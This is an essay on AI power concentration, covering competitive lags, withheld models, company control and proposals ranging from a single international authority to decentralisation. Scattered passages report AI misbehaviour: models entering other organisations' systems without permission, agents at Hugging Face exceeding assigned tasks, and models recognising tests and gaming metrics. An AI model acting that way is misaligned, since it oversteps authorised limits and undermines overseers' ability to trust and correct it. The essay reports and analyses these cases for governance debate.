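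Mozilla's data suggest that open-weight models double their time horizon every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5, and at those rates followers would catch up in about a year. But METR's newer estimate has frontier models doubling faster than either rate. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

The biggest omission from these figures is private models. If a company's internal model were three months ahead of its best public one, the lag in the first row would roughly double. At the faster pace, the leader would then be about 3.2 times ahead instead of 1.8.

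Time horizons are also an imperfect scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A leader with twice the follower's time horizon may therefore have a larger practical advantage at some task lengths than at others. Errors in the human times matter less here. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that they could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that shifted every model's horizon by the same factor would leave the ratio between leader and follower unchanged.

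Tests may overstate what any of these models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in practice than tests suggest. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is far short of 27 hours.

A time horizon also doesn't show how many copies of a model its owner can run. A company with a hundred times as many chips as its rival can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model. For some purposes, a lag hardly matters. A government can use last year's model to watch camera footage, but to break into a well-defended network, it may need a better model than the defenders have.

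### Models held back

Companies can also widen the gap on purpose. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but found its practical advantage in discovering them unclear.

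On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The most restricted stage had lasted about two months. By 4 November, according to Raschka's figures, anyone could download an open-weight model with a higher general score than Fable 5. Open-weight models lag further behind at hacking, the skill that worried Anthropic, so their general scores overstate how well they compare on it. But anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. A head start like this gives defenders time to make repairs, but it does not keep the capability in a few hands for long.

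A longer restriction may be coming. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

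Restricting a dangerous model to internal use would keep it away from criminals, but also from rivals, outside researchers and everyone else who might act as a check on its owner. If the model were good at AI research, its owner's lead could grow as described above, while followers would have none of its outputs to learn from. Stopping training would instead give followers a chance to catch up. Outsiders might not know how large the gap was, because groups such as METR get into the companies only on the companies' terms, as Mother Jones points out.

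Financial pressure discourages AI companies from keeping their strongest models secret. A company has to sell something to cover its enormous bills for chips and electricity, and its customers can leave if a competitor releases a better model. This pressure would weaken if the companies agreed to withhold their best models, or if one of them could earn enough by using its model without selling access to it.

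### Who controls the companies

Very few people make these decisions. Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gives outside shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through their own company.

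The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing voting control. That control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company's rules allow it to be amended.

The trust and the founders can partly restrain each other, since neither has full control. Shareholders who wanted more profit could not force the company to release a model that its leaders thought dangerous. But shareholders also could not overturn a bad decision by those leaders, so customers, employees, courts and governments would have to stop it.

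### Engels and Hayek on monopoly

The fear that competition will end in a few giant owners is older than AI. In 1844 Friedrich Engels, later co-author of *The Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx, argued that large property must absorb small property. He reasoned that large manufacturers have proportionally lower costs and so drive out small ones, and that every crisis speeds this up. He expected the middle classes to disappear, leaving only "millionaires and paupers", and thought no law short of abolishing private property could prevent this.

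Robin Hanson, who quotes the passage in *The One Ruler Obsession* on Overcoming Bias, answers that inequality and concentration did increase, but far less than Engels feared, except where Engels's own ideas inspired the increase. When Hanson asks his students to propose property rules for the solar system, about a third express a similar fear that one person or organisation will take over everything, and about as many want a single government agency to decide every dispute.

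In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek argued that technology does not make monopoly inevitable. Many of his contemporaries believed that modern machinery made big firms so efficient that competition was bound to disappear, leaving a choice between private monopoly and state planning. Hayek cited an American government inquiry that had found no proof that large firms were generally superior. He also argued that if technology were the cause, monopolies should have appeared first in Britain, the oldest industrial economy. They had instead grown up behind tariffs in the United States and Germany, and the German state had encouraged cartels. Hayek added that a more complex economy is harder to direct centrally, for reasons he soon set out in his essay on dispersed knowledge.

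Engels's argument is stronger for AI than for most industries, because training costs are enormous while extra customers are comparatively cheap to serve. Vincent and colleagues update the argument. They reason that because information is easy to copy, its price tends towards zero, and the profit goes to whoever has the scale to exploit it. Each merger then makes the combined firm stronger than its parts were separately. At the extreme, they think, this could leave wealth and information with very few owners, or even one.

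In 2026, though, the industry still has several strong competitors and falling prices. Companies in China and the United States offer the kind of evidence Hayek used. They use much the same technology, but the leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights and the leading American ones mostly do not. The technology allows both, so the difference must come from strategy, law and market position. Public policy can also make it harder for smaller firms to compete, for instance if only the largest can get chips, permits for power stations and government contracts.

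A reader of Hanson's post answered fears of monopoly with a common argument, that a dominant firm has to keep its prices low or new competitors will appear. The argument works well for firms that sell last year's capabilities, because open-weight models already compete with them. It works less well at the frontier, where a new competitor would have to raise billions of dollars and then wait for chips.

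### When a company can defy a government

A company that dominates a market can charge too much, but a government can tax it, break it up or take it over. Commercial power becomes political authority when a company can make rules that people can't refuse, and no government can stop it.

The English East India Company reached this point in Bengal. It had its own army, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor, too weak to resist, granted it the right to collect the region's taxes. Its army eventually numbered more than 200,000. But the company depended on a charter that Parliament could change, and after the Indian rebellion of 1857 the British government took over its territories.

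AI companies don't have armies or collect taxes. Their data centres, like a grain harvest, are large, stay in one place and are easy to seize. Governments can also act quickly against companies, as President Trump did against Anthropic. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public two days before trading was due to start.

A government loses this advantage if it depends on one company's AI and, unlike the Pentagon, has no other supplier. A company far ahead of its rivals would be harder to punish, especially if its models ran the government's cyber defences or advised the officials who regulate it.

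A government that can overrule every AI company may also take control of their models. Power over AI would then be more concentrated than when several companies competed, even though no company had become too strong. The American government is best placed to do this because three leading developers are in the United States. Courts, legislators and voters might still restrain it.

They would have to act in time, though. In November 2026, about nine months after Trump's order, the courts had still not settled Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete grows more than fivefold in nine months.

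## Proposals for one controller of AI, and for many

If courts and voters may be too slow to check whoever has the strongest AI, it matters a great deal who has it in the first place. Proposals range from one authority for the whole world to capable AI in everyone's hands. The case for a single authority usually rests on a version of Hobbes's argument:

1. Developers race because none of them can trust the others to stop.
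2. Some uses or failures of advanced AI could be catastrophic.
3. Only a common power over all the developers can prevent these catastrophes.

AI companies are racing partly out of distrust and partly for profit. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to set a good example, which gives its rivals another reason to hurry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the example works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Competition can therefore spread caution as well as haste, but a company gives up much less by adopting a practice that attracts staff than it would by stopping development.

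Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, wrote in November 2026 that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". It knew of no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This shows that nobody can yet rule out an AI catastrophe, but not that one is likely.

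The claim that only a common power would work is the most doubtful of the three, because it depends on what developers want. If a company would rather see everyone stop than win the race, it is like Hobbes's peaceful neighbours and needs proof that the others have stopped, which inspectors could provide. If it would rather win, it will carry on whatever the others do, so someone has to be able to penalise it.

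| Design | Do developers race out of distrust? | Could AI cause a catastrophe? | Is a common power the only remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Yes | Yes | Yes within the country, but abroad it relies on staying ahead |
| One international body | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Yes | Yes | No, if rivals can watch and stop one another |
| Wide distribution with stronger defences | Partly | Yes | No, except perhaps in an emergency |

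### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would have some form of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to take over AI research and make years of progress in about one year, which could give whoever was ahead an overwhelming military advantage. He argued that startups could not protect the technology from Chinese spies, and he did not believe any government would let them control such a weapon. Companies might still do much of the work, as defence contractors do, but the president would be in command.

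This is mainly a forecast, but Aschenbrenner also defends the outcome on Hobbesian grounds. He argues that a single project would end the race inside the United States, and that a comfortable lead over China would let the project slow down when safety required it. He would rather trust a government with two centuries of constitutional checks than a startup's chief executive. He later founded a fund that invests in AI, so he has a financial interest in how fast the industry grows.

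In December 2026 several American companies are still competing, though Aschenbrenner's dates have not yet passed. Congress, the courts and the project's own staff would have to check the president. President Trump, however, posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His view resembles Hobbes's argument for central control. Congress and the courts could get technical advice from the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, but it receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

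Rose Hadshar's essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for the research group Forethought and based on ideas from Tom Davidson, compares one Western project with several. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. A single project would stop American companies from racing each other, but it might also frighten China into racing harder. Guards and counterintelligence officers could protect one site better than five, but a project containing everything worth stealing would attract more determined thieves.

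On both counts Hadshar found it hard to say which arrangement was safer. She saw a clearer difference in concentration of power, because several projects can expose and resist one another, while a single project could let its few leaders seize the country. She tentatively concluded that merging the projects would do more harm than good, and she rejected the view that a merger was inevitable. Aschenbrenner could answer that private companies run by a few executives would be no safer, but that is a reason to regulate them and does not by itself favour merging them.

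### One international body

Countries outside a national project can race against it or attack it. Nick Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which would leave nobody outside. His definition in *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) covers a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine, provided that it could prevent threats to its own supremacy. A singleton would be the most complete concentration of power possible unless voters could dismiss it, in which case power would not be concentrated.

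The controller might be the AI itself. Amodei suggested, while stressing his uncertainty, that AI systems might one day give people resources for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding. In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak compares this to parents who provide for their children and decide when to punish them, and thinks the arrangement is rather like a benevolent dictatorship.

Most proposals for an international body are more modest. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how the projects used their systems. They argued against stopping superintelligence altogether, because the benefits were so large, the cost of building it was falling and more developers were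 joining every year. They thought stopping it would take something like global surveillance, and even that might fail.

The *Multinational AGI Consortium*, a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, is closer to the Baruch Plan. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Under the proposal, member states would jointly govern one international laboratory and share what it produced. Only that laboratory would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and the member states would enforce a ban everywhere else. But the state that hosted the laboratory could seize it, and a member that suspected others of cheating would have good reason to run a secret project.

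Any such body needs something to count. Baruch's inspectors could have started with uranium ore, and their modern successors could start with chips, which only a few companies can make. But an inspector who finds a data centre still has to learn what its chips are doing, and the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its capability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal"). California's law on frontier models uses 10^26 as its threshold, so an international agency that copied it would have missed most of that year's models from one of the world's leading developers.

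The inspecting body could lower its computing threshold, but it would have to keep lowering it. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the threshold must fall to an eighth of its original level within two years. Each cut would subject more laboratories, universities and firms to inspection, so a body that began by inspecting a handful of companies would end up inspecting thousands of organizations.

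Governments would also have to agree on who gives up their advantage first, the issue on which the Baruch Plan failed. The United States leads in AI now, as it did in atomic bombs in 1946.

### Rivals who threaten each other

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the same danger but argues that states can restrain each other without a common power. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper was published, and moved to Meta a few months later to lead its work on superintelligence. The paper describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and might eventually bomb the data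 centres.

Each state would control its own AI, checked by the threat of foreign sabotage. Hendrycks and his two co-authors think this is roughly the situation already. To make it more stable, they propose, for instance, that states tell each other what would provoke an attack and that they build data centres far from cities. The three also want to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage would not deter.

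The name recalls nuclear deterrence, but the timing is different. A country with missile submarines can wait, because it can still retaliate after an attack. A country that waits too long to sabotage a rival's AI may find that the AI can defend itself. Like Hobbes's neighbours when surprise was deadly, it has reason to act early and on slight suspicion. It also has to judge its rival from outside, where ordinary progress in a company's private models might be hard to tell from a bid for dominance.

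### Limits that companies set themselves

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman credit competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, so their plan would leave several companies developing AI. The plan didn't specify the limits, who would enforce them or the penalty for breaking them, although Altman and Brockman had wanted an inspectorate three years earlier.

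In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a yardstick for the limits. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, which it learns to do in a first stage of training called pretraining. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a large set of unseen text. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5's log-perplexity was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91, while OpenAI's newest models are below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, these scores correspond to typical probabilities for the correct token of 37%, 40% and at least 45%.

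These small steps have brought large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and the models below 0.8 have transformed mathematics and computer security. Pachocki concedes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A limit on perplexity would therefore work more like a speed limit than a ban on any particular danger. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki thinks this is urgent because AI could be making fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

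Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures in return. This exchange was a small act of mutual restraint, since each company gave its rivals a clearer picture of its progress. But Kaplan thinks perplexity would make a poor limit on its own. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. This can make a model far more capable without improving its perplexity, as the figures that IT之家 reports for OpenAI's models show.

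| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure and to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to raise its score instead of doing the task. Larger pretrained models have behaved better in Anthropic's automated tests, where the misbehaviour score falls from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns, though, that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. If larger models do behave better, a limit on pretraining could hold back the better-behaved models.

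Pachocki had admitted several of these weaknesses, including that companies use different test data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of its progress came from later stages of training. The scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have more effect now than it would have then.

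Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies and make each company wait before using a new model to build the next one. Both men work for companies that the limits would bind, so outsiders have reason to examine any measure the two agree on.

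American companies have signed a looser agreement. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

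Hobbes would have called this a covenant without a sword. The accord could still reassure companies that want to be careful if the auditors publish their findings, but it would not stop a company that preferred to win. Amodei has called for legislation to require risk assessments, testing and independent evaluators, and to help manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Such a law would put a common power over American companies, but one that courts and voters can already check.

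### Does China have to agree?

The usual objection to such a law is that Chinese companies would carry on and take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than most people think. The newsletter, which covers Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. In its account, distillation and borrowed methods save Chinese developers effort, and they lose some of that help when the American developers slow down.

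ChinaTalk also points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing falls behind by only about a third of a step. China's shortage of chips makes it harder for Chinese companies to use the opportunity.

ChinaTalk expects limits on computing, or on using AI for AI research, to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of new models might preserve or even widen the lead, because Chinese companies would have less to learn from. But capabilities would grow just as fast during a delay, and the strongest models would stay with a few American companies for longer, so the delay would protect the country's lead by concentrating power inside the country.

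These are estimates about a situation that has never occurred, and they depend heavily on how much Chinese companies gain by following. Even so, they weaken the claim that nobody can risk slowing down without a common power over everyone. A leader with some margin over its rivals can slow down a little on its own, though not indefinitely.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants governments to agree on rules as well. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, a group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks. AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

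Governments would keep their sovereignty under this plan and have to police their own companies. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, and the institute is due to publish draft technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Shared standards could help countries trust each other's inspections, and a careful government needs that trust before it restrains its own developers.

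The compact's weakest point is the United States, which has three of the leading developers and a president who has dismissed international guardrails. Timing is another problem, because Burnham hopes for signatures at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 but concedes that the world cannot wait until then to act. At METR's latest doubling time, the frontier time horizon would grow about tenfold between his announcement and the summit.

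Some campaigners want a firmer agreement. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international deal to slow AI down. Public pressure could matter, since voters in a few countries can influence most of the governments that would have to sign. China's leaders do not have to win an election, so they would need other reasons to agree.

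### Hammond's AI and Leviathan

These plans assume that governments will be strong enough to carry them out. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, questions this in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation. Restating Hobbes in economic terms, he argues that as technology lets each person do more harm to their neighbours, living side by side becomes harder, and a society ends up with either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. Hammond thinks free societies survive in what Acemoglu and Robinson call the narrow corridor between the two, and that AI could push them into either one.

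AI could push governments towards despotism because it makes people easier to watch. Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraph lines reached new places, politicians could monitor distant officials, and the federal bureaucracy grew. But he expects AI to weaken liberal governments on balance, because companies will adopt it faster and face fewer legal limits. For example, if AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the American constitution would still protect a suspect from having to take the test, but an employer could analyse a secret recording of the same person's face.

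In the third essay of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond imagines what happens if the American government hardly changes. He starts from the taxi trade in New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to 10% in five years and much of the power to set the rules moved from a public commission to companies such as Uber. In his scenario, the rest of government goes the same way. By the early 2030s tax revenue is falling, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and disputes move to private arbitrators. Neighbourhoods buy their own drones and face-recognition cameras. By the 2040s some countries are police states or Gulf-style monarchies, some are failed states, and others are open societies with highly capable digital governments like Estonia's, and the strong ones conquer their failed neighbours.

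In this scenario, collapse can lead to despotism. It also raises the risk from AI itself, because at the end no government is left to stop engineers in a private city who are about to switch on a superintelligence.

Hammond calls this informed speculation, and events so far support it only in part. Britain has seen the kind of overload he had in mind. Its cyber security agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, and one attack forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. But states have not retreated. Washington could still punish Anthropic, and cities that let Uber in can still ban it, as London twice tried to do. Hammond also expected the largest models to be easy to control, but Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have since reported models that reached beyond their test environments, including four cases in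 which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

He proposes that democracies use AI in government, give up functions that it makes obsolete, and agree on new limits to public and private power. This would keep authority with elected governments, but it would require rapid change from the institutions that, in his account, are the slowest to change.

### Many owners and stronger defences

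Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would reduce the need for a strong ruler by making attacks harder, just as a good wall in the game between neighbours reduces the penalty needed to keep the peace. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he called for faster progress on technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, indoor air cleaning, vaccines and tools that help people judge what is true. Many people and organisations would keep power over AI and check one another.

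Buterin cites Switzerland as an example, where mountains helped small communities stay independent and largely govern themselves. Hammond also admires Switzerland, but compares it with Afghanistan, whose mountains are also easy to defend. There, the mountains helped insurgents escape the state, which led to constant violence. Strong defences may let people live without a despot, but the Swiss also have working courts and a working government.

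Barak, who works at OpenAI and teaches at Harvard, wants a similar spread of power. In *All Watched Over* he argues that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He answers those who think safety requires one controller by arguing that governments have long cited threats to justify taking away people's freedoms. Some of the threats were real, such as the Soviet spies in the United States in Senator Joseph McCarthy's time and the terrorists the National Security Agency was pursuing when Edward Snowden worked there. But he thinks that, in hindsight, the loss of liberty was not worth it. He also doubts that a central power set up for an emergency would later give way to a decentralised society, since bloody revolutions have often ended in authoritarian rule.

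Barak's examples show that a real danger does not justify every measure taken against it. They are a weaker guide to dangers on the scale Bostrom describes, because a spy or terrorist whom the government missed in those years could not have killed a tenth of humanity. His demand for evidence is more useful. He wants people to invest in safeguards, but also to test how large a risk is and whether a measure reduces it. People could reasonably require a government to meet that standard before giving it more power over AI.

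Dean Ball, who also works at OpenAI, shares Barak's fear of concentrated power. Both wrote in a personal capacity. But Ball argues that America's founders did not want power spread as thinly as possible. He says they described government in terms of Newton's physics, as bodies held in orbit by opposing forces, with a central power in the place of the sun. He would accept collective action against a small class of serious risks, as long as it is kept as narrow as possible.

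His strongest example against relying on decentralisation is a recent incident in which no one intended harm. At Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had neither foreseen nor authorised. Spreading such agents among more owners does not make any of them more obedient. If each operator independently has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, a single operator will have one about once a century, but a hundred operators will have a 63% chance of at least one in any given year.

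That comparison leaves out how much harm each accident does. If one operator's AI is far ahead of everyone else's, nobody may be able to contain it when it goes wrong. A hundred operators with similar systems would have more accidents but also more means of stopping them. Decentralisation is therefore safer when defenders can contain accidents, but more dangerous if a single accident could be irreversible. Barak and Ball disagree more about how common irreversible accidents will be than about the value of liberty.

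In a follow-up essay in 2025, Buterin suggested, as a last resort, building a shutdown mechanism into industrial AI chips. The chips would keep running only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each signed a permission every week. The same signatures would cover every chip in the world, so the bodies could not switch off one country's AI and spare another's. He thought this might cut the world's computing power by 90% or more for a year or two while people prepared. Any one of the three could stop the chips by refusing to sign, which makes a shutdown easy but also gives each body a threat to use against the other two. The mechanism would not affect chips made before the rule, and the few companies that make the chips would have to build it in.
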